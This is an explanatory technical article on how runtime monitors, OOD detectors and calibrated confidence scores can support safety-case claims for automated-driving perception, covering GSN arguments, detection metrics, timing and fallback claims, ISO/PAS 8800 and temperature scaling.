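# Uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detectors as evidence in safety cases for driving perception

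## Safety cases, unknown inputs and silent failure

An automated driving system uses perception models, which are neural networks that take in camera, radar or lidar data and output labels and positions for the things around the car. Engineers train these networks on recorded examples, but a car on the road can encounter things the recordings lacked, such as an overturned trailer or fog thicker than any in the data. A classifier will normally return a label for those too. Many developers therefore add a monitor, which scores each input or output while the car is driving and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. The score may come from the network's own confidence, from disagreement among several networks, or from a novelty detector, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. A flag means that the rest of the system should not rely on the perception output.

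Before such a car goes on public roads, someone has to argue that it is safe enough, and that argument often relies partly on the monitor. How far it can rely on the monitor depends on how often perception fails without the monitor flagging it.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For an automated car, this environment is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. The safety guarantees may not hold outside the ODD.

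Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that grew out of a project at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a document from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets out its rules. Boxes hold claims and pointers to evidence, and arrows show which box supports which. Suppose that a car for the European market reads speed-limit signs with a camera and adjusts its speed to match. A very small safety case for that function might look like this:

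| GSN element | What it holds | In the speed-limit example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | G1: Misread signs do not make the car dangerously fast |
| Context | The scope of the claim | Public roads in Europe, by day and by night |
| Strategy | The reasoning from sub-goals to goal | Argue separately over familiar and unfamiliar inputs |
| Sub-goals | Narrower claims | G2: On signs like those in the training data, the network misreads fewer than one in 10,000. G3: On any other input, the monitor raises a flag and the car uses the limit stored in its map |
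| Solutions | Pointers to evidence | For G2, results on fresh test images. For G3, results of the monitor on images of unfamiliar things |
| Assumption | A statement left without support | The test images resemble what the car will meet in traffic |

According to SCSC, GSN records an argument that somebody asserts, and using it does not make the argument true. The diagram helps a doubter point to the weak box. They might question whether G2 and G3 together cover every input, or whether anyone has a reason to believe the assumption. G3 is the hardest to support, because it concerns inputs that nobody foresaw and all the evidence for it comes from inputs that somebody collected.

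Developers can also back one claim with several lines of argument, which safety engineers call argument legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) treats a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim at some level of confidence. In one of its examples, a protection system's software handles 4,603 test demands without failing. If the tests are independent and representative of real operation, an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Another leg could be a mathematical proof that the program meets its formal specification. That leg rests on a different assumption, that the specification captures what the engineers wanted.

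The second leg is meant to compensate for weak assumptions or thin evidence in the first. But Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that legs will often be independent. For example, a single failure in testing would also refute a proof-based claim that the program has no faults. G2 and G3 above cover different inputs and G1 needs both, so they are not legs in this sense. A second leg for G1 would be something like a million kilometres of test driving without a dangerous misreading. The difference is hard to see in GSN, because SCSC interprets two strategies under one goal as both necessary to it.

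### Why nobody can specify perception line by line

Programmers of conventional software write its rules themselves, so an assessor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that machine learning derives the rules from training data by induction, so a specification must also cover the data and the learning process. For example, a sign reader has no line of code for recognising a 50 sign with a sticker on it, and that requirement is represented, if at all, by pictures of signs with stickers in the training data.

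Engineers can still specify much of what perception must do. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, use the example of a pedestrian, whom they define as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. A requirement can state what perception must establish about that person (pose, movement, activity), at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty, and which lighting, clothing and degrees of occlusion matter. But it cannot list the pixel patterns that make up a pedestrian, so developers have to rely on examples, and the set of examples is always partial. They can measure how well their data cover the conditions they have thought of, but for the "unknown unknowns" Czarnecki and Salay see no substitute for extensive testing and data collection in the field.

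Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in their work on safety cases, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, where they argue that a dataset is at best an incomplete description of the problem. This incompleteness makes unknown inputs a safety question. Even a high test accuracy describes behaviour only on inputs like those in the test set. Applying it to the road requires assuming that training, test and road data all come from the same distribution. This is called the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on open roads.

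### Three unreadable signs

An input can be unknown in more than one way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe.

A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so the safety case does not claim that the car can read it and only needs some means of recognising that the car is out of its domain. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, so the safety case must cover it, but it occurs in so few training images that the network may not learn it. The network can also fail to learn a sign despite adequate data, because developers choose their training settings to get the best overall score, and those settings can still produce poor results on one particular sign.

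An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. The Chinese sign is OOD, and the rare sign is OOD or close to it. The unlearned sign is not, because the training set contains plenty of similar pictures. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly and include the unlearned sign, because it falls outside what the model has effectively captured. The narrower sense matters for any monitor, because comparing inputs with the training data gives a good basis for flagging the Chinese sign, a shaky one for the rare sign and none for the unlearned sign. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that OOD detection cannot suffice on its own, since it doesn't address errors on in-distribution inputs.

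The boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) is not the same as the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Engineers specify the ODD in writing, while the training distribution depends on what data were collected. At the highest of the usual levels of automation, a car must be able to drive anywhere, so its ODD is the whole world. A Chinese road sign is then inside the ODD, but it is still OOD if the training data contain no such signs.

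### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Write *x* for the image and *y* for its correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images *p(x)* changes, but the distribution of correct labels for a given image, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. This happens when a model trained on daytime images is used at night, when a camera begins to blur, or when a car designed for American roads is exported to Britain.

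In a semantic shift, the labels change. Hodge and colleagues divide semantic shift into label shift and concept shift. In label shift, *p(y)* changes but *p(x|y)* does not, as when a new class of object appears, such as a new type of sign. In concept shift, *p(x)* stays the same but the correct labelling *p(y|x)* changes, as it would if a government gave an old sign a new meaning.

Researchers agree that a new category counts as OOD. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) found no consensus on covariate shift, where known categories appear under changed conditions. Some test sets leave such images out and others treat them as OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count them as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. That is a reasonable goal for classifiers,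 but a driving network may still miss a pedestrian at night. A monitor can score well at detecting new categories without ever having been tested on night images.

The other distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a distant, half-hidden figure may fill too few pixels for anyone to tell which way it is facing, and more training images would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is typically because there were too few data to determine the model's parameters, so more images would help. A monitor for unknown inputs has to detect epistemic uncertainty, and a score that mixes the two kinds will also rise on blurred but familiar objects.

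"Aleatory" and "epistemic" uncertainty mean something different in safety engineering than they do for a neural network, which causes some confusion. For Zhao and colleagues, aleatory uncertainty concerns whether the system will fail on a given demand, and epistemic uncertainty is the assessor's doubt about a claim in the safety case, such as "it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000". The network's epistemic uncertainty is a number computed on board for each image.

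### Four outcomes, and three ways to score them

A perception output is right or wrong, and the monitor either flags it or does not. Henne and colleagues lay out the four combinations. They use the terms "certain" and "uncertain" where the table below uses "unflagged" and "flagged".

| | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Normal driving | False alarm: the car falls back for no reason |
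| **Output wrong** | Silent failure | Caught error: the car can still fall back in time |

A network may, for example, mistake a pedestrian for a harmless static object. If its confidence is low, the error can trigger a fallback that avoids the collision, but if its confidence is high, nothing intervenes and the failure is silent. The term "silent failure" is also used in medical imaging. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared a range of confidence scores on four biomedical tasks under various distribution shifts and found that none reliably prevented silent failures.

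The most direct measure is the remaining error rate, which Henne and colleagues define as

remaining error rate = wrong and unflagged outputs ÷ all samples.

The companion metric, the remaining accuracy rate, is the share of all outputs that are correct and unflagged. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the remaining error rate as a rough measure of a model's safety and the remaining accuracy rate as a rough measure of its effectiveness, provided that the system has a safe fallback for low confidence. There is a trade-off between the two. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Henne and colleagues could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% by accepting a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The other 23% of outputs were therefore flagged, and more than half of those flags were false alarms.

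The remaining error rate can hide a monitor's failures because it divides unflagged errors by the total number of test images. If a test set of 10,000 images includes 50 of a sign the network never learned, and the network misreads all 50 without a flag, the rate rises by only half a percentage point, even though the monitor missed every one. A very accurate network will also score well with no monitor at all. Crediting the monitor itself therefore requires a second figure, the share of wrong outputs that it flagged.

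Work on novelty detection mostly reports other metrics. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) among the usual ones. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ordinary inputs flagged as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn ordinary input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, it does not measure how the monitor will behave at the single threshold a car has to use.

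FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, fixes a threshold, but it has two meanings, depending on which inputs count as "positive".

In image classification the ordinary inputs are usually the positives. *In or Out?* (2023) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as well. This counts missed novelty. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines it this way. In road-anomaly segmentation, where a network scores every pixel of a street scene for strangeness, the anomalous pixels are the positives. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) sets the threshold to find 95% of anomalous pixels and reports the share of ordinary pixels flagged along with them. This counts false alarms. (Being a count of pixels, it can also hide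 a small object that the network missed altogether, a drawback that *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) notes too.)

An FPR95 of 20% means different things for the image classifier and the road-scene network. For the classifier, it means that the detector misses 20% of novel inputs at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that threshold produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. For the road-scene network, it means that the detector misses 5% of anomalous pixels and flags 20% of ordinary ones. Converting one figure into the other requires the underlying scores.

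The field of application doesn't determine which class counts as positive either. Zhang and colleagues work on image classification and treat the OOD images as positive. Becktor and colleagues, who found papers that cite one another but switch conventions without saying so, add a subscript to FPR95, ID or OOD, to show which class is positive. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ordinary ones, but then links it to "false alarms", which are the opposite error. Hodge and colleagues sensibly advise developers to write measurable requirements, in the form of a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. Unless the requirement also names the positive class, a supplier could meet it with a detector that limits the wrong error.

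AUROC and FPR95 also don't measure whether the perception output was right when they are used to score how well a detector separates novel inputs from ordinary ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) traces this to separate research communities that all aim to catch a classifier's failures but test for different things. In the speed-limit example, a high AUROC would be some evidence for G3. The road sign the network failed to learn falls under G2, and a detector can miss it every time without lowering its score.

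## The argument that unknown inputs are flagged, claim by claim

In the speed-limit example, sub-goal G3 is that the monitor flags any unfamiliar input and the car falls back on its stored limit. Anyone who signs off G3 also accepts that the monitor reacts to the right inputs, that it reacts soon enough, and that the stored limit is safe to drive by. Safety engineers split a goal like this into smaller claims until a test could refute each one.

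For driving perception in general, the goal, F, can be that *the monitor flags hazardous perception errors on unknown inputs in time for a safe response*. The context is the ODD and anything just outside it that the car could still meet. The strategy is to follow an unknown input from the camera to the brakes and make a claim about each step.

| Sub-goal | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| F1: The score rises on unknown inputs that perception gets dangerously wrong | Scores and perception errors, measured together on inputs the monitor's designers never saw |
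| F2: The threshold catches enough of these inputs | The share of hazardous errors flagged at the one threshold the car uses, against a target from the hazard analysis |
| F3: False alarms are tolerable | Flags per hour of ordinary driving, and what each flag makes the car do |
| F4: The flag comes in time | The longest delay from image to flag on the car's own computer, against the time the response needs |
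| F5: The response is safe | Tests of the fallback in the situations that raise flags |
| F6: The monitor itself is trustworthy | Its own requirements, training data, independent tests and behaviour under faults |

F1 and F2 also rest on an assumption, that the unknown inputs in the tests resemble the ones on the road.

### The evidence behind each claim

F1 concerns errors, but many detectors measure novelty. Hodge and colleagues note that some papers treat "in-distribution" as meaning safe and "out-of-distribution" as meaning unsafe. They give the example of a ground robot trained on images from buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its network often becomes very uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

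Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, show how a developer could test F1, using a much simpler system than a camera network. Their neural network estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, and they accept errors of up to 3°. They disturbed the inputs with noise, offsets, delays and dropped values, and recorded how much each disturbance degraded the estimate. They wanted a detector to raise few flags where the estimate was still acceptable, and more as it got worse. None of the four detectors they tried did this for every disturbance, and even the best was inadequate when the inputs had a constant offset. They conclude that OOD detection alone may not be sufficient, and suggest simple sanity checks for some of the disturbances.

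F2 needs a number for "enough", and that number has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI, shows the derivation for ordinary misses by a traffic-sign detector. It starts from the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From that, the number of stop signs the car will pass and the number of frames the camera gets of each, it derives a requirement that the network detect correctly in 95% of frames where a stop sign stands within 80 metres. A developer could derive a target for the monitor in the same way, but would need to know how often unknown inputs occur. Unlike the stop signs along a road, nobody has counted these, and Hodge and colleagues list estimating their frequency among the open challenges.

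Counting only missed frames can also mislead. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) allow their detector to miss an object in one frame out of five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Scattered misses therefore do little harm. But an unfamiliar object may look just as unfamiliar in the following frames, so for F2 developers should count missed objects as well as missed frames.

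False alarms belong in the safety case because a car that stops for no reason risks a rear-end collision. Hawkins also limits false detections of stop signs for this reason. The evidence for F3 therefore has to include what the car does after a flag. Ten false alarms an hour may be harmless if the car only switches to a stored speed limit, but not if it makes an emergency stop each time.

F4 is the claim most often left without evidence. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer that consider the worst case. In an example from Gauerhof and colleagues, a car approaches a crossing at 60 km/h and must identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, which they take as the comfortable stopping distance. At their assumed braking rate of 20 km/h per second, the car would stop in three seconds and 25 metres. That leaves 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds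 at 60 km/h, for perception, the monitor and planning to share. An average running time measured on a laboratory computer does not show that a monitor fits into its share of that time.

Gauerhof and colleagues leave F5 to others. Their requirement for the vehicle is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where "Ego" is the car, and they require the object detector to perform in every situation inside the ODD. Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe or to manual driving, and engineers handle the safety of that transition at the vehicle level. This division of work is reasonable, but the vehicle engineers then need to know how often the monitor misses an input or flags it late.

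Under F6, the monitor is a safety component that can have faults. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between filters, which are part of the perception network, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A filter is efficient, but its performance depends closely on the network's, which weakens any claim that the two fail independently. A wrapper produces a separate output, though developers may have to trade its performance against the network's. The monitor's training data also need checking. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who gave 20 OOD detection algorithms training data with unreliable labels. Overall detection performance clearly fell, and the effects were hard to predict.

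### Whether the claims add up

Even if all six claims have good evidence, the goal may not follow from them. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, found such a gap in a much smaller argument. They added a step to a pedestrian detector whose predicted boxes were sometimes too small. The step enlarges every box to 1.9 times its width and 1.2 times its height, the largest corrections any box in their example's training images needed.

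Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian inside the ODD. They gave two pieces of evidence: the training data faithfully represent the ODD, and on the training data the enlarged boxes always cover the labels, which are the boxes that mark the pedestrians' positions. They translated this argument into logical formulas and tried to derive the goal with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The derivation failed, though most readers would probably accept the argument. It failed even under an extremely strong reading of "faithfully represent", in which the network behaves the same way throughout the ODD as it does on the training data. Two premises were missing: that the labels themselves cover the pedestrians, and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

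The gap also affects numerical confidence. Some safety engineers combine their confidence in each piece of evidence into a single figure for the goal. If they had 100% confidence in both pieces, this method would give 100% confidence in the goal, even though the goal does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat such a figure as an upper bound at most.

The gap between the test set and conditions on the road is larger for Goal F. Developers can at least try to collect a representative sample of pedestrians in the ODD, but they have no list of unknown inputs to sample from. Once somebody has collected pictures of overturned trailers and tuned the monitor on them, overturned trailers are no longer a fair test of whether it flags unknown inputs.

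Small shortfalls at each step also combine into a larger one. Suppose that the monitor flags 95% of hazardous errors on unknown inputs, that 95% of those flags come in time, and that the response is safe in 95% of those cases. The car then handles 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the errors safely. This calculation is valid only if developers measure each share on the cases that passed the previous step. For example, testing a fallback on an empty track gives little evidence that it will be safe at the crowded junction where the monitor raised the flag.

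### What published arguments ask for

In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann presented an early GSN argument for machine learning in automated driving. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) find in *The missing link* that the argument stays at a high level. Cheng and colleagues, including Burton himself, include it among arguments that lack a sound logical connection between their low-level claims and their goals.

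Salay and colleagues see a general problem in how safety cases connect a component's performance to the safety of the car. They cite a template with two sample claims. One is that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

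The top goal of their own template is an acceptable bound on the probability that the car crashes because of a misperception. They divide the bound among *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario, such as waiting to turn left, with the sequences of misperceptions that would lead to a crash in it, such as overlooking an oncoming car for several frames. For each pattern, developers bound how often the scenario occurs, how often the misperceptions occur and how often a crash results. They must also show that they have covered all the hazardous misperceptions in the scenario. Further steps separate the conditions that affect perception, and the argument ends in error rates for single frames, which developers can estimate by testing.

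This gives the word "hazardous" in goal F a usable definition. Failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while failing to detect a distant one may not matter. In such an argument, a monitor contributes only if it lowers the probability of a crash, so flagging unusual but harmless inputs would contribute nothing. Salay and colleagues also mention ensembles, in which several components make up for one another's misses, as a remedy for a component that falls short of its target. Treating disagreement among the components as a warning is a different use, and the safety case would have to support it with F1 to F6.

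Practitioners' own requirements can be much vaguer. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what people may want from an uncertainty estimate. In an automated car, they might want it to "contribute to defensive driving and compliance with the traffic law", which no test could refute. A factory might want fewer than one product in 10,000 to leave the plant with a defect, which inspectors can check by counting. A hospital might forbid software to mark up a CT scan unless the software is 99.5% certain. An overconfident network could meet this numerical condition on every scan, including the ones it gets wrong.

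Sicking and colleagues propose five steps to close the gap. Developers collect the requirements, turn them into measurable acceptance criteria, choose or build an estimator, and then test it in two stages. For goal F, this order means developers would settle what F2 and F3 require before choosing between, say, dropout and an ensemble, so they could not adjust the target to suit a technique they already had.

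Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) come closer to covering all of goal F in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. They want a detector to find novel data that signal a rise in risk, with "sufficient accuracy and timeliness" for the system to reach a safe state. The top claim of their GSN argument is that the remaining risk of colliding with obstacles is sufficiently low. Ensemble disagreement is one of several measures that support this claim.

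The experiment is small and tests how agents choose actions, not perception. Software agents learn to cross a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, then encounter a kind of obstacle they have never seen. Averaged over all positions, the probability of an unflagged collision with the new obstacle was 4.2% without a monitor, 0.39% with a basic ensemble monitor and 0.25% with a refined one. By these figures, the monitors prevented about 91% and 94% of the collisions. The probability of a false alarm was about 11% for both.

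Eilers and colleagues assume that the agent avoids the obstacle whenever the monitor raises a flag, so F4 and F5 hold by assumption. The refined monitor also relies on information that no car would have. It compares the ensemble's disagreement in the original scene and in one where a familiar obstacle replaces the unknown one, so something must already have identified the unknown obstacle, which is what the monitor is meant to do. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable comparison scene to future work. They also list ways their argument could fail, including an incomplete description of the environment and tests that miss unknown corner cases.

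In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) include driving conditions in the argument. Their example is automated valet parking, with this requirement: "The ego vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians, unless its velocity is zero." They estimate the object detector's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off. The result becomes one node in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes feeding into it. Other nodes represent the completeness of the training data and conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. When the car's sensors detect rain, the software enters that in the graph and recomputes the level of confidence in the detector.

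This makes sense, since the same dropout score may be less trustworthy in fog than in clear weather. But experts initially set many of the tables, and the graph contains only conditions identified in the hazard analysis. Thick fog will change the confidence level, but an overturned trailer on a clear day leaves the weather nodes unchanged, so flagging it again depends on the dropout score. The measure of data completeness has a similar weakness. It is the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the dataset divided by the total number of samples, so a thousand pictures of one foggy car park count as much as pictures of a thousand different ones.

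Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees to refine the boundaries of the ODD from simulation runs. In heavy rain at more than 57 km/h, one of the resulting rules oddly counts the car as inside its ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside when visibility is better. This reading assumes that the rule's fog value means visibility in metres, as it does in their table of conditions. An engineer should check such rules before a safety case relies on them.

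### Detectors before release and on the road

Hodge and colleagues find uses for OOD detection throughout a system's development. Engineers writing the specification set bounds, such as the heaviest rain the car must handle, which are also the basis for deciding what counts as out of distribution. During data collection, detection can expose gaps in coverage and images that do not belong, and so support claims that the data are complete, relevant and accurate. One of the examples is SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with a published safety case. During training and verification, flagged inputs show where the model has not learned its domain, and developers can then collect more data or revise the ODD. The criteria for release can also include the frequency and accuracy of detection.

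On the road, a detector can flag individual anomalous inputs, track slower shifts in the overall data and pick out new scenarios for engineers to study later. After a shift, engineers may need to retrain both the perception model and the detector, and update the safety case.

The uses before release require much less of a detector than goal F does. An engineer reviewing flagged training images has no millisecond deadline, and a false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss. This difference affects how Hodge and colleagues judge Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks. They consider both insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, but accept them for verification and for systems with a low safety integrity level, a grade that reflects how much a system's safety depends on the function. Their judgment is a single sentence citing earlier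 work, so it carries less weight than failure rates measured on the road would. Still, a developer could reasonably use the same ensemble twice in a safety case, as fair support for a claim about the training data and as weak support for F.

### What the standards require

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), covers AI in the safety-related functions of cars. According to its introduction, the applications are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document focuses on principles from which each project can build its own assurance argument, so it probably does not set a minimum detection rate for monitors.

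ISO/PAS 8800 applies both where AI performs a function and where AI acts as a safety mechanism. It therefore covers a learned monitor with its own safety requirement, which is a good reason to keep F6 as a separate claim. The document has sections on deriving requirements to manage uncertainty, on metrics and threshold design, and on technical safety measures during operation. One annex gives an example structure for an assurance argument, and another covers architectural and development measures. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but impose no requirements.

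Hawkins restates some of the binding requirements. Developers must argue that their chosen measures are effective, and must identify and report cases where the AI meets its safety requirements for only part of the input space. If the chosen measure is a monitor, the argument for its effectiveness will have to contain something like F1 to F6, although Hawkins's restatement does not break it down this way.

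ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry. The report classifies AI by *usage level*, which depends on the task, and by *technology class*, which depends on the complexity of the problem and on how well existing safety standards apply to it. Existing standards are enough for Class I. ISO matches the uses covered by ISO/PAS 8800 to usage levels A1, A2 and C, but does not otherwise base the standard's requirements on this scheme. According to Scholz and colleagues, UL 4600 sets out safety principles for autonomous products, including those based on AI.

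### Simple image checks and learned detectors

Hawkins's step-by-step application of ISO/PAS 8800 to the traffic-sign detector includes a simpler kind of protection. A pre-processing step may reject an image before it reaches the network if the image is too dark or noisy, or if the camera has detectable damage such as dead pixels. A rejection could then trigger a safe state in the car.

An explicit check like this is much easier to argue for than a learned detector. Engineers can measure brightness without reference to any training set. They can choose a limit, darken test images until the check rejects them, and find out how well the network reads signs just above the limit. Hawkins describes a comparable test that uses artificial haze to simulate fog. The chosen network kept its required mean average precision of 0.9 (a combined score for finding, labelling and placing signs) up to a haze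 level of 0.5. Engineers could set a haze limit directly from that result. A brightness check also runs in a short, predictable time, so evidence for F4 would be easy to get.

But explicit checks catch only what their designers thought of. In Hawkins's example, the training images come from German roads and the car is meant for Britain. The developers removed German signs that Britain does not use, but the German images would contain no examples of a sign used only in Britain. Such a sign would be an unknown input inside the ODD. A sharp, well-lit image of it would pass all of these checks, though a learned detector might flag it.

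A developer who uses both a brightness check and a learned detector should give them separate goals in the safety case. Tests can provide strong support for the claim that the car rejects images below a certain brightness. If the same goal also covered unfamiliar signs, thousands of correctly rejected dark images could hide the learned detector's failure to flag most of the signs.

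## Calibrated confidence scores

The easiest learned monitor to add is a threshold on the confidence scores that the perception network already produces. A network that reads road signs outputs a confidence with every label, so a developer only has to choose a threshold and flag any label whose confidence falls below it. This would satisfy F1 if confidence dropped on the unknown inputs that perception gets dangerously wrong. The usual evidence for trusting a confidence score is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a network is calibrated, 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right.

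### How a classifier produces a confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The class with the largest p becomes the label, and that p is the confidence. Suppose a sign classifier can recognize three signs, and a picture produces logits of 6 for a 50 sign, 2 for an 80 sign and 1 for a 30 sign. The label is 50 and the confidence is about 98%.

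The formula does not guarantee that the 98% is the true chance of being right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the deep networks of the time were typically overconfident, and traced part of the problem to training. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce this quantity by raising the network's confidence. Late in one training run on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the network's probabilities became less reliable, as shown by a rise in the negative log-likelihood on the test images.

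### Calibration error and temperature scaling

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues use 15 of equal width), compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m and n is the total. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 16.53%.

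Their preferred correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax:

calibrated confidence = the largest value of softmax(z ÷ T)

With T = 2, the sign reader's logits become 3, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence falls from 98% to 82%. The label is still 50, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. Developers choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on validation images not used in training.

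This single number cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, with a full matrix of weights, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small validation set. The single-number correction is quick, simple and effective, but Guo and colleagues make the closed-world assumption that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution.

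### Ten silent failures at 99% confidence

Suppose a network gives 10,000 ordinary inputs a confidence of 0.99 and gets 9,900 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. It then gives ten novel inputs the same confidence and gets them all wrong. Its accuracy falls to 9,900 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.989, and its calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.001. Guo and colleagues' lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10 with temperature scaling was about 0.003, so nobody would see a problem in the new figure. Yet a threshold of 0.99 or lower flags none of the ten failures, and a higher one flags them along with all 10,000 ordinary outputs.

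In this example, calibration error rises by the share of novel inputs multiplied by the confidence assigned to them. Rarer novel inputs affect the average less, however dangerous they are.

The 100 ordinary errors are also silent. Calibration does not require a network to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies would be perfectly calibrated.

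Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If a network assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 daytime and 100 night-time outputs, and 95 of the daytime outputs and 85 of the night-time outputs are right, then 180 of the 200 are right and the ECE is zero. Yet the network is wrong 15% of the time at night, when its confidence implies 10%. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of cancellation to prove that improving calibration on each of two groups of images does not guarantee an improvement on the two combined.

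Calibration is measured as an average over a particular distribution. A safety case that cites an expected calibration error (ECE) should name that distribution, and it needs a separate ECE for any driving condition that matters on its own, such as night driving.

### Scores for boxes, and none for missed objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Calibrating the score requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. *Beyond Classification* (2023) describes two ways to read a score of 0.8, either as an 80% chance that the IoU exceeds some threshold or as an expected IoU of 0.8. Under the first reading, modern detectors turned out to be generally miscalibrated. Two of them, RetinaNet and FCOS, had the same average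 precision on medium-sized objects but different calibration errors, so a good benchmark result does not guarantee well-calibrated scores.

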